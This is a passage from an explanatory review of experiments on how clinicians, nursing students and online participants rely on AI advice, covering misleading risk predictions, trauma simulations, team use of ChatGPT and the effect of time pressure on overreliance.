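If the percentages are instead changes in the gap, a 100% loss means that participants rated emergency patients and other patients alike. A larger loss means they were more worried about the other patients than about the emergency patients. On either reading, participants would have done better to ignore the AI in those cases.

### Wrong predictions need not be more persuasive

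The losses were nearly twice as large as the gains. This imbalance can arise even when right and wrong predictions influence people equally, so it doesn't by itself show that people are especially easy to mislead. In the invented case, participants moved 60% of the way from their own rating to the AI's prediction both times. The wrong prediction did more harm than the right one did good only because it was further from their own rating.

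That is likely to happen when people are good at a task and the AI is not. AI Frontiers reports that the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses handled easily without AI. In such cases, a right prediction helps little, while a wrong one can move a nurse's rating far from the correct one.

Right and wrong predictions influenced participants equally, though wrong ones should have influenced them less. Follow-on analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell the two apart. The participants and the algorithm were good at different cases, so a team that followed the better judge on each case would have outperformed both. Instead, wrong predictions cancelled out the participants' advantage on the cases they found easy.

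Morey and colleagues think the AI changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI. Their explanation is possible, but a rating alone cannot show whether a participant's view of the patient changed or the participant compromised between their own view and the AI's.

### Why the annotations made so little difference

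In this experiment, adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. People often propose such explanations as a safeguard because they expect a nurse who can see the evidence to notice when a prediction does not fit it. Rayo told Ohio State University that the bar "swept everything else away".

The annotations did influence participants when shown without the bar, so participants had not simply overlooked them. They helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, though both effects were weaker than those of the predictions. Annotations are therefore not a neutral check on the AI, and an algorithm that misjudges a patient may also highlight the wrong data.

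Later work by the same group offers one explanation for the bar's dominance. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) rank displays by how assertively they intervene. Highlighting information is among the least assertive options, while stating a conclusion, such as a recommendation, is moderately assertive. They warn that assertive interventions can make people perform much worse when they are misleading.

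The bar was also much easier to use. Participants had to rate their concern, and a 15% chance of an emergency translates almost directly into a rating of 1 or 2. With a highlighted heart rate, they still had to decide how serious it was, how it fitted with the other readings and whether it outweighed the AI's conclusion. A student with little clinical experience may have had no confident judgment to weigh against the AI's percentage.

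The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether the number or the solid red bar had the effect, because no version presented the same prediction less prominently.

The result raises doubts about one of the group's own recommendations, that displays should reveal when an automated system has misread the situation, ideally by showing its output beside related information. The combined display already showed contradictory data beside the prediction, and that was not enough. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations still need testing in practice.

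Explanations have had mixed results with specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the AI also marked the parts of the image behind its prediction. The gain from adding the marks was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised 76 dermatologists' average accuracy from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. Both experiments' averages combine right and wrong predictions, so they do not show whether an explanation can help someone reject a wrong one.

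### Testing the person and the AI together

Morey and colleagues designed the experiment as an example of *joint activity testing*, a method their laboratory has developed since 2020. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as evaluating people and machines as one system while the challenge increases. The aim is to predict how the system will cope with untested situations.

Researchers choose cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does badly. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the researchers plot their performance against the level of challenge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that such graphs can reveal brittleness, the point at which performance collapses. In the nursing experiment, the main challenge was a misleading prediction. If participants had noticed the AI's errors and compensated for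 them, their performance would have fallen only to about its level without AI, but it fell much further.

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives the researchers' two minimum requirements for using AI where mistakes are dangerous. Developers should measure how people and AI perform together, and include cases where the AI performs strongly, moderately and poorly. In their own article, the researchers add that fixing each failure found in testing does not make a system safe, because tests always miss some failures and fixes can introduce new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from unforeseen errors.

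The laboratory was using the method well before this experiment, and had applied it in four domains by October 2021, according to CSEL's notice *Joint Activity Testing*. Most of its projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers admit that the method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and needs considerable expertise. They are writing software and a guide to make it easier. They have an interest in its success, since their university advertises it for commercial use in healthcare, defence and aviation.

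### How a better average can hide missed emergencies

Testing people and AI together is not enough if the results then go into a single average. Suppose that nurses monitor 100 patients, of whom ten are heading for an emergency. These figures are invented:

| | Emergencies recognised | Other patients judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses without AI | 9 of 10 | 70 of 90 | 79% |
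| Nurses with AI | 6 of 10 | 84 of 90 | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, yet missed emergencies increase from one to four. The AI prevents many false alarms, which is valuable on a busy ward, but a hospital that saw only the accuracy figure would not know that more emergencies were being missed.

Averaging the concern ratings causes a similar problem. If a right prediction improves a rating by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 110%, the average effect stays positive until about 35% of the predictions are misleading. The gains may also matter less than they appear to. Suppose a nurse calls for help whenever concern reaches 5. Raising an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 8.5 changes nothing, because the nurse would have called anyway, but lowering it to 3.7 means the nurse doesn't call.

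The same objection applies to setting a minimum accuracy for AI. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate that AI must be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses face complex tasks. An AI could reach 89% and still make most of its errors on emergencies. Tajima had to base the simulation on laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and calls for tests with nurses.

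### Students and only ten patients

Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 people are too few to show how practising nurses respond. Experienced staff would probably resist wrong predictions somewhat better. Tajima cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses in which longer experience made people less susceptible to wrong advice about wounds. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern among radiologists, though wrong suggestions still cut the accuracy of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, however, students and qualified radiographers did not differ significantly in accuracy. The results from students may therefore overstate how much wrong predictions would harm licensed nurses' performance, but some harm is likely.

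The number of patients is a more serious limit. Rayo has high confidence in the findings because 462 people took part. A sample that large gives a precise picture of how people like them judged these ten patients, but little evidence of how they would judge others. The ten cases had to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions, so the results for the most misleading ones must depend on very few patients.

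The wrong predictions seem to have been the algorithm's own errors on real patients, which makes them realistic but ties each error to a particular patient. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes the same problem in an experiment with chest X-rays. Every participant saw a given image with the same right or wrong advice, so the effect of bad advice was hard to separate from features of the image. Morey and colleagues can partly address this problem because they know how people rated the same patients without AI. The difficulty of a case cannot by itself explain why ratings got worse when the prediction appeared, but it could affect how much worse they got.

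The researchers deliberately included poor predictions, so the experiment does not show how often an AI would mislead nurses on a real ward. Unlike ward nurses, the participants also could not examine a patient or consult a colleague.

### Practising clinicians and hospital wards

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of the nursing experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem with 259 practising clinicians. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When its predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI.

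Each decision was whether to give a treatment, so guessing at random would also be right 50% of the time. The wrong predictions therefore removed the clinicians' advantage over chance, much as the nursing participants lost their ability to tell patients apart. The two measures differ and the estimates are imprecise, but the similar results make it less likely that the nursing result came only from inexperienced students or ten unusual patients.

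Jabbour and colleagues also hid the wrong predictions from some of the clinicians and told them that the model was deferring to them. Accuracy recovered only partly, and these clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had been told not to. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. A hospital's system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would fail to hide some of them.

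*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation of an AI alert that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. Fewer inpatients died after the hospital introduced the alert, but this association does not prove that the alert was the reason. The alert did not need a nurse's approval, so a nurse who doubted a correct prediction could not block it. If the algorithm wrongly rated a patient as safe, staff would still have to notice the emergency themselves.

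Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes another approach, which researchers tested in a randomised trial. The system's hourly risk scores draw on how often nurses check a patient, so the prediction includes the nurses' own worry. This could preserve nurses' judgement, which a misleading bar overrode in the Ohio experiment. It could also fail in a new way if a low score reassured nurses and they checked the patient less often, which could lower the score further.

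## Trauma care: physicians deciding alone and student teams deciding together

When a badly injured child reaches hospital, a trauma team may have only minutes to decide whether to give blood or call for brain surgery. The ambulance crew reports first, then monitors show vital signs, and examination findings come in one at a time, so the team often has to decide before it has all the information. Two simulation experiments have tested AI advice in trauma care. Clinicians working alone made more correct decisions when an AI gave them recommendations, although they had usually settled on an answer before seeing its advice. Medical students working in teams did no better when they could ask ChatGPT, and they talked less.

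### Twelve timed cases with a simulated AI

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner from six US hospital systems for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. All had completed the standard course in advanced trauma life support, but 22 of the 35 were residents or fellows, doctors still in specialist training.

Each participant watched 12 online videos based on real cases from a children's hospital in Washington. A voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about 90 seconds while a monitor showed the child's vital signs. Participants could choose treatments at any point until 30 seconds after the voice stopped. The analysis covered two of these choices, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

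Three of the cases came with no AI. Another three came with an AI summary, which listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal or changing values. The remaining six came with the summary and, after the voice stopped, a risk prediction and a recommendation about each treatment. The researchers controlled what the AI displayed and assigned each participant nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

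The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, picking children whose need for blood or neurosurgery was borderline according to a statistical model. Some of the "right" answers are debatable. For transfusions, two physicians reviewed each child's records, and the researchers dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. For neurosurgery, the right answer was whatever the child's doctors had done.

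### More right decisions with recommendations

The researchers excluded one participant who had trouble viewing the videos. The other 34 made 816 decisions. The odds ratios below come from the paper, and the percentages come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*

| AI support | Decisions | Right | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
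| None | 204 | 55.8% | |
| Summary | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Only the improvement with recommendations was statistically significant. Participants got about nine more decisions right in every hundred, a smaller effect than the odds ratio of 1.80 may suggest. The odds of a right decision are the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones, and the percentages in the table give an odds ratio of only 1.43. The published figure is higher because it comes from a model that accounts for the difficulty of the decision and the participant's specialty, among other things.

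The two AI displays did not differ significantly when compared directly (odds ratio 1.44, 95% interval 0.96 to 2.14). The experiment therefore shows that the summary and recommendation together worked better than no AI, but not that adding the recommendation to the summary caused the improvement.

Participants took about as long to decide with AI as without it. This comparison may have missed the time it takes to read a recommendation, because participants often finished a case before the recommendation appeared, and the time limit ended the case for everyone else 30 seconds later.

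### Most of the gain came before the advice appeared

The obvious explanation for the gain is that participants read the recommendation, noticed that it contradicted their answer and thought again. Mastrianni and colleagues give this explanation, and some participants described doing so. But the timing of the answers suggests that it accounts for only a small part of the gain. This is how often final answers were right, depending on when participants chose them:

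| AI support | Chosen before the voice stopped | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

Recommendations appeared only when the voice stopped, yet the early answers in those cases were already 8 percentage points more accurate than early answers without AI. Early answers were also the great majority. The paper's breakdown of the 408 decisions in these cases shows that participants had finished 134 of them and moved on before any recommendation appeared. In another 194, they saw the recommendation but kept the answer they already had. That makes 328 early answers. Three decisions ran out of time, which leaves 77 later ones. The extra right answers in each group, compared with no AI, come to roughly:

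$$328 \times (0.64 - 0.56) \approx 26 \qquad\qquad 77 \times (0.68 - 0.55) \approx 10$$

So about 26 of the 36 extra right answers were ones that participants had chosen before they could see any advice.

The 64% is slightly too high. When someone corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, that answer moved from the early group to the later one, which made the remaining early answers look better. Counting everyone's answer as it stood when the voice stopped gives about 62% or 63%, still well above 56%.

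The summary probably did not cause the early gain. Participants saw the same kind of summary in both AI conditions, but only 55% of their early answers were right when no recommendation was due to follow it. People may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation, or learned from earlier recommendations what to look for in later cases, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

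The early gain could also be due to chance. Even if participants had chosen all 204 of their no-AI answers early, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference would run from about −1 to 17 points. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these participants scored higher in the cases with recommendations, but weak evidence that they did so because they took the advice.

### What participants did with right and wrong advice

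The same breakdown shows how people who already had an answer, and stayed to see the recommendation, responded to it. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched either corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one.

| Answer when the advice appeared | Advice | Kept the answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 51 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 29 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 88 | probably 3 |
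| Wrong | Wrong | 26 | 1 |

The "probably 3" is a correction. The paper reports 69 wrong final answers after right advice, but its breakdown adds up to only 66 and lists 15 of those as switches to a wrong answer. A phrase has probably dropped out, because the matching sentence about wrong advice has one more category, for people who gave their first answer after the advice appeared. Most likely, three people switched to a wrong answer and 15 gave a wrong first answer, since it would be odd for 15 participants to abandon right answers that the AI had just confirmed.

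Underreliance was far more common than overreliance. Participants who first answered incorrectly kept their answer in 51 of 66 cases after correct advice, while those who first answered correctly abandoned their answer in only 2 of 31 cases after incorrect advice. By contrast, incorrect predictions strongly swayed the nursing participants in the Ohio experiment, who saw the AI's prediction alongside the patient's data.

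On the more likely reading, switching produced a net gain of 11 right answers out of 408 decisions. Some people might have changed their minds without advice, so not all 11 may be due to the AI.

Participants' accuracy also did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). If they had been using the advice, they should have been more accurate when it was right. The result therefore fits participants who mostly ignored the advice or never saw it, and does not show that they handled wrong advice well.

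Real trauma leaders might be harder to protect from wrong advice than the participants in the experiment, who could go to the next case as soon as they had answered. In a third of decisions, participants did so before the recommendation appeared. A doctor at a bedside cannot leave the patient, and the recommendation would stay on the screen in front of the whole team.

### Early advice rests on less information

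Showing recommendations sooner, the obvious remedy, would leave the AI with less information to work from. In about half of all decisions, participants chose a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs in hospital, but before hearing any examination findings. An AI advising them at that point would not have had those findings either. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that this problem is less serious in radiology, where a system can analyse the whole image before the doctor opens it. In a resuscitation, the AI gets each piece of information when the team does, or later.

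The best moment for advice depends on how many decisions are still open and how much better the advice is than people's own judgement. If $u$ is the share of decisions still open, $a$ is the accuracy of the advice and $h$ is people's accuracy without it, and if everyone who is still undecided follows the advice, then:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = u \times (a - h)$$

Suppose that people are right 56% of the time on their own. These numbers for the advice are invented:

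| When the advice appears | Decisions still open | Accuracy of the advice | Extra right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20% | 90% | 6.8 |
| Halfway | 50% | 75% | 9.5 |
| Halfway, with weaker advice | 50% | 65% | 4.5 |

In this example, advice given halfway does more good than advice at the end only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. This calculation leaves out the harm caused by delay. Advice that arrives after a team has started preparing a transfusion may help little even if the team accepts it, and doctors who hesitate while a patient gets worse may need early advice, even if it is rough. The calculation also leaves out the risk that people will stick to early advice after later findings have contradicted it.

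An AI could give advice at more than one moment. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it could tell the team how likely the next piece of information is to change the recommendation, how long it will take to get, and how the patient may change in the meantime. A surgeon deciding whether to wait for a brain scan before operating needs this information. The researchers also suggest that displays should point out missing information. Their own display showed whether each reported finding was normal, but did not draw attention to examinations that nobody had done yet. The experiment did not include any of these ideas.

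### Who used the advice and who ignored it

Eighteen participants said they considered the AI's recommendations, and 12 said they ignored them. Those who used them mostly treated them as a check on a decision they had already made. An emergency physician with 39 years of experience found disagreements with the AI useful even when it might be wrong, because they forced a pause. A surgeon with 22 years of experience found them "discomfiting" and said they led to second-guessing. Another emergency physician changed some answers after seeing the advice but wasn't sure the changes were right.

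Some of those who ignored the recommendations thought they lacked nuance. Others did not trust them because they knew nothing about how the system had learned to make them, a fair objection since the researchers had deliberately withheld this information. Yet when the researchers surveyed 19 physicians to plan the display, 17 wanted recommendations, while only three wanted details of how the model was developed and only three wanted to know how well it performed. Clinicians may not realise that they need a system's track record until a recommendation conflicts with their own judgement.

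Participants were less suspicious of the summary, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". They also ranked it as more effective than no AI, although it raised the share of correct decisions by only half a percentage point. A summary can also mislead, as the AI's annotations sometimes did in the Ohio experiment, and people may be less alert to a misleading summary than to a bad recommendation.

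Several participants worried that colleagues might lose confidence in them if they overruled the AI in a real emergency. They also worried that if the patient died, a recommendation stored in the medical record could be used against them in court. The worry seems greatest for junior doctors. A surgical resident with two years of experience said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", because the resident assumed the system had learned from the best standard of care. Another resident thought disagreeing would be hard but possible, because doctors already overrule test results that don't fit the patient.

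The experiment could not test these fears because participants answered anonymously and alone, with no senior colleague watching and no patient to harm. In a real trauma room, junior doctors might follow wrong advice more often than the 2 cases in 31 suggest.

### Student teams with ChatGPT on a laptop

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, by Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, reports a small Finnish trial in which participants worked in teams. Forty-one final-year medical students took part between January and April 2025, in eight teams they had formed at the start of the academic year. The researchers randomly chose four teams to receive a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model then available for free. The other four teams had no LLM.

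Each team worked through the same 18 scenarios. A short video introduced each one, and then the students treated a mannequin or a simple model and answered questions about diagnosis and treatment. Teams with ChatGPT could ask it anything at any time. Nobody had taught them how to use it, because the researchers wanted to see how students would use it naturally. All four teams wrote to it in Finnish, mostly with short, broad questions about definitions, procedures and when to use a treatment.

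The teams with ChatGPT answered fewer questions correctly, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = .06). It came from only four scenarios:

| Question | Right without ChatGPT | Right with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| List the structures in each compartment of the lower leg | 2 of 4 teams | 4 of 4 teams |
| Describe how to fix a broken shin bone with a metal nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
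| Identify and rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when to open the chest after inserting a drain | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The other 14 scenarios | 56 of 56 answers | 56 of 56 answers |
| Total | 67 of 72 (93%) | 60 of 72 (83%) |

Most of these questions tested knowledge, and only the one about opening the chest concerned an urgent decision. All eight teams managed a blocked airway and a tension pneumothorax (trapped air in the chest that can stop the heart). The median times for the pneumothorax were 12.5 seconds without ChatGPT and 15.5 seconds with it. The trial therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT made the students worse at handling emergencies.

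All four teams with ChatGPT got the same 15 scenarios right and the same three wrong. ChatGPT may have given each team the same bad answers, but Gustafsson and colleagues did not keep the conversations, so nobody can check. If it did, teams that use ChatGPT risk all making the same mistake, which is less likely when each team has a different human adviser.

The facilitators noticed several factual mistakes in the Finnish replies, and students agreed that they had come across inaccuracies (median 4 out of 5). The students still wanted to use LLMs in future training (also median 4). The model was small and replied in Finnish, which limits how far these errors apply to LLMs today, and a current model would probably make fewer.

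### Less talk, and raters who knew why

Facilitators rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5. All four teams without ChatGPT averaged 5, while the teams with it averaged 3, 3, 4 and 5 (P = .08). The facilitators reported that students with ChatGPT often turned to the laptop or read ChatGPT's replies in silence, and left decisions to it without enough discussion or checking. The other teams talked through the cases. Average response times were similar, probably because time spent reading ChatGPT's replies replaced time spent talking.

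With eight teams, a gap this large can easily arise by chance. Eight scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. Because five of the eight scores were 5s, the teams without ChatGPT would all have 5s in five of those divisions, and the teams with ChatGPT would all have 5s in another five. Random assignment would therefore produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, 14% of the time (10 in 70), which makes the result weaker than the published P value suggests.

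The ratings have other weaknesses. The facilitators could see which teams had the laptop, and they used an unvalidated scale. The scale rewarded students for speaking and taking turns, so a team that read silently would lose points even if it decided well. The researchers also registered their plan on the last day of the study and had not chosen a main outcome in advance. The written observations of silent reading are more convincing than the scores, but they come from the same facilitators.

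It is unclear whether the AI or the laptop made the students quiet, because the teams without ChatGPT had no laptop. A group with a textbook or a search engine would have shown whether any written source has the same effect.

Students' confidence in managing trauma rose in both groups, but less among those with ChatGPT (P = .02). This difference is also statistically doubtful. The paper's methods section rules out comparing the groups on individual students' ratings, but the results section includes that comparison, and the analysis did not account for the shared experience of students in the same team. If the difference is real, the feedback after each case may explain it, because students who had just learned that they and ChatGPT were wrong had reason to feel less confident. Four weeks later, the two groups scored about the same on a short quiz (84% with ChatGPT and 89% without).

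Less discussion within a team matters only if discussion helps, and there is some evidence that it does. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a systematic review, includes a trauma simulation in which teams completed more of the essential steps when their leader communicated better. The correlation was above 0.9 in two scenarios but only 0.29 in the third, and the statistics imply that only about six teams took part in the third. Discussion also gives team members a chance to object, so a student who knew when to open a chest could not correct ChatGPT's answer if the team never talked about it.

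### Teams that talked more with a shared screen

AI does not always make teams quieter. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that people who work with an AI fall back on brief exchanges about the task and stop explaining their thinking to one another. They base this on an earlier experiment about creative work under time pressure, and acknowledge that there is little research on communication in health care teams. Two hospital simulations had different results.

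In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues gave 14 anaesthetist-nurse pairs a case of malignant hyperthermia, a rare and deadly reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Half the pairs had a touchscreen above the patient. When they entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed the symptoms to check and six alternative diagnoses in order of likelihood. The system was a prototype, and a researcher in another room updated the symptoms by hand.

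Without the screen, the anaesthetist often reasoned alone or explained the diagnosis to a senior physician by phone while the nurse listened. With it, the anaesthetist and nurse worked through the list of symptoms aloud together, and nurses offered opinions more often. Nurses with the screen also reported a lower workload. However, pairs with the screen were no faster to reach the diagnosis, averaging 545 seconds against 519 without it. They also involved the senior physician later, which could be dangerous if the pair was wrong.

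The design of the tool may explain the difference from the Finnish trial. The screen faced both people, started from a diagnosis they had suggested, and listed things for them to check together. Students with ChatGPT had to type a question on a laptop and read a paragraph, which is easier for one person than for five. ChatGPT also gave answers, which left less to discuss. Seven pairs used the screen and four student teams used ChatGPT, so this comparison can only suggest what to test next.

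The second simulation, *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023), involved 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four. They used an AI ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and had an average of almost three years' experience with it. The better and worse teams consulted it about equally often, but in the better teams, looking at its data was more likely to lead someone to propose a new explanation or challenge a colleague's actions. This does not prove that the habit improved their care, because good teams may do more with any information. Still, it suggests that what a team says after consulting an AI is more informative than how often the team consults it.

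Shaikh and Eppich note that the established rating scales for medical teamwork were designed for all-human teams and do not measure whether a team asked the AI the right question or overruled it for good reasons.

### What experience changes

The clinicians in the American experiment rarely changed their answers to match the AI, while the students in Finland often left decisions to it. Neither experiment compared experts with novices on the same task, so they don't show whether experience explains the difference, though it may make people less likely to follow both bad and good advice. The clinicians also received unrequested advice at the end of a case, when they had usually made up their minds, whereas the students could ask at the beginning, before anyone had committed to an answer. Experienced doctors might defer more if they could also ask early.

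The American experiment included people at very different career stages, but it does little to settle the matter. Accuracy did not differ significantly between trainees and those who had finished training. The paper does not report whether trainees switched their answers more often, which would be the better test of the junior resident's fear. Critical care physicians were more accurate than emergency physicians, but the analysis included only four critical care physicians.

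Experience should help most when the advice is plainly wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, used unsafe recommendations that its designers expected most clinicians to find inappropriate. The wrong recommendations in the trauma experiment concerned borderline decisions, on which experienced doctors might reasonably disagree. A harder problem, also raised in the intensive care study, is that an AI built to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend something experienced clinicians would not do, and may give no reason. They will then know from experience that the advice is unusual, but not whether it is dangerous or better than their own plan.

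## What time pressure does to reliance: timed puzzles and a staged fire

Neither trauma simulation had an unhurried version for comparison, so they cannot show how time pressure itself changed people's use of AI. Laboratory experiments can, because researchers can set the same task with and without a time limit. Their results suggest that time pressure makes people follow bad advice more often when it arrives with the problem, but may make them follow advice less often when they have already given their own answer. A bystander on the phone usually receives advice along with the problem. An older experiment with a robot guide and artificial smoke felt much more like an emergency, but its results are harder to interpret.

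### Prescribing medicine to sick aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people online to act as doctors for a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules took two steps. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure combined with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers.

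Each alien had two acceptable medicines, and the better one accounted for more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the other and 0 for anything else. The AI recommended the better medicine about 60% of the time, the other acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", which participants could check against the rules.

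One group saw the AI's advice with the puzzle. A second answered first and could change their answer once the advice appeared. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants accepted. This definition is broader than usual, since half of those recommendations were for an acceptable medicine.

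To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. Participants who took longer than 60 seconds on an alien faced no penalty.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. But people who had worked against the clock once kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were not a clean comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 new participants therefore worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any:

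| AI advice | Score, no timers | Time per alien | Overreliance | Score, timers | Time per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 s | | 51% | 44 s | |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% | 76 s | 41% | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 79 s | 36% | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

When advice was shown with the puzzle, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. The score fell only slightly, from 77% to 74%. One reason is that only 40% of the recommendations were second-best or wrong, so the increase affected about seven aliens in a hundred. Another is that people in a hurry lost less by giving up their own judgement. Without AI, they scored 51% on average, so accepting a second-best medicine, which earned half a point, was about as good as deciding alone.

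Time pressure therefore made people less critical of the advice and made it more valuable to them. The AI raised the average score by 23 points with timers and by 11 points without them. More overreliance doesn't necessarily mean that people are using an AI badly, because the alternative may be a rushed guess.

Bad advice was probably easier to catch in the puzzles than it would be in an emergency. All the information was on the screen, the AI's reason was easy to check, and the researchers had excluded 75 people who failed the practice puzzles. A bystander told to "raise the shoulder above the heart" has no set of rules to check the advice against.

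### When 14 seconds are worth two points

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice with the puzzle scored 74% in 41 seconds, and people who answered before seeing it scored 76% in 55 seconds. Answering first raised the score by two percentage points but took 14 seconds longer. Without timers, the same gain took only three extra seconds.

If many patients are waiting, the faster arrangement gives a much higher total score. In 20 minutes, a person taking 41 seconds per alien would treat about 29 and score 21.7 points, while a person taking 55 seconds would treat about 22 and score 16.6.

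For a single patient, the answer depends on how quickly delay does harm. Let $V$ be how much a right decision raises the chance of survival compared with a wrong one, and $c$ the chance of survival lost per second of delay. Answering first is worthwhile if:

$$0.02 \times V > 14 \times c$$

According to research that Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues cite, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for every minute without CPR. If those are percentage points, 14 seconds without CPR lowers the chance by 1.6 to 2.3 points. Even at the lower figure, a right decision would have to raise the chance of survival by more than 80 points to justify the wait, which is hardly possible.

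Suppose that a trauma team is deciding whether to give blood, and that the right choice raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Two extra right decisions in a hundred would then raise the average chance of survival by 0.4 points. Waiting 14 seconds helps only if the patient's chances are falling by less than about 1.7 points a minute. For an asthma attack that has been building for 12 hours, a 14-second delay does almost no harm, so any real gain in accuracy justifies it.

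However, the two-point difference in scores was not statistically significant, and given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about two points worse to six points better. On this evidence, designers can be fairly sure that making hurried people answer first slows them down, but not that it makes them more accurate.

### People who overrely consistently

The delay may be worthwhile for some people, even if the average doesn't show it. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant one. Those who accepted more bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. Judging from the reported statistics, roughly two thirds of people stayed in the same half.

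The researchers think this tendency may be a lasting trait, but 20 minutes on one kind of puzzle cannot show that. They also tried to predict it from personality questionnaires but found only marginal associations, and the figures for those cannot all be right. For example, the paper gives a correlation of −0.28 with 136 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07, but such a correlation would be highly significant.

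On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more overreliant people scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own answer. In the group that saw a mix of arrangements, answering first took about 23 seconds longer on average. Even if the chance of survival fell as fast as it does in a cardiac arrest, a 15-point gain in accuracy would justify that delay if a right decision raised survival by about 18 to 26 points.

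This result is much weaker than the main one because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, which probably had only about two dozen overreliant people working under time pressure. At 54 seconds per alien, each would have seen about 22 puzzles, including only three or four hard ones with a given arrangement. The less overreliant people scored about the same with either arrangement and were usually faster with the advice first.

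Swaroop and colleagues propose that an AI could learn how a person responds to advice and slow down only those who accept too much of it. A hospital system could learn this about a nurse who uses it every day. An AI dispatcher has no history with a first-time caller and cannot spend ten minutes testing how they respond.

### Whichever answer comes first tends to stick

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they encounter. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people often stop as soon as they reach a plausible one. If that is right, people with less time should end up closer to the first answer.

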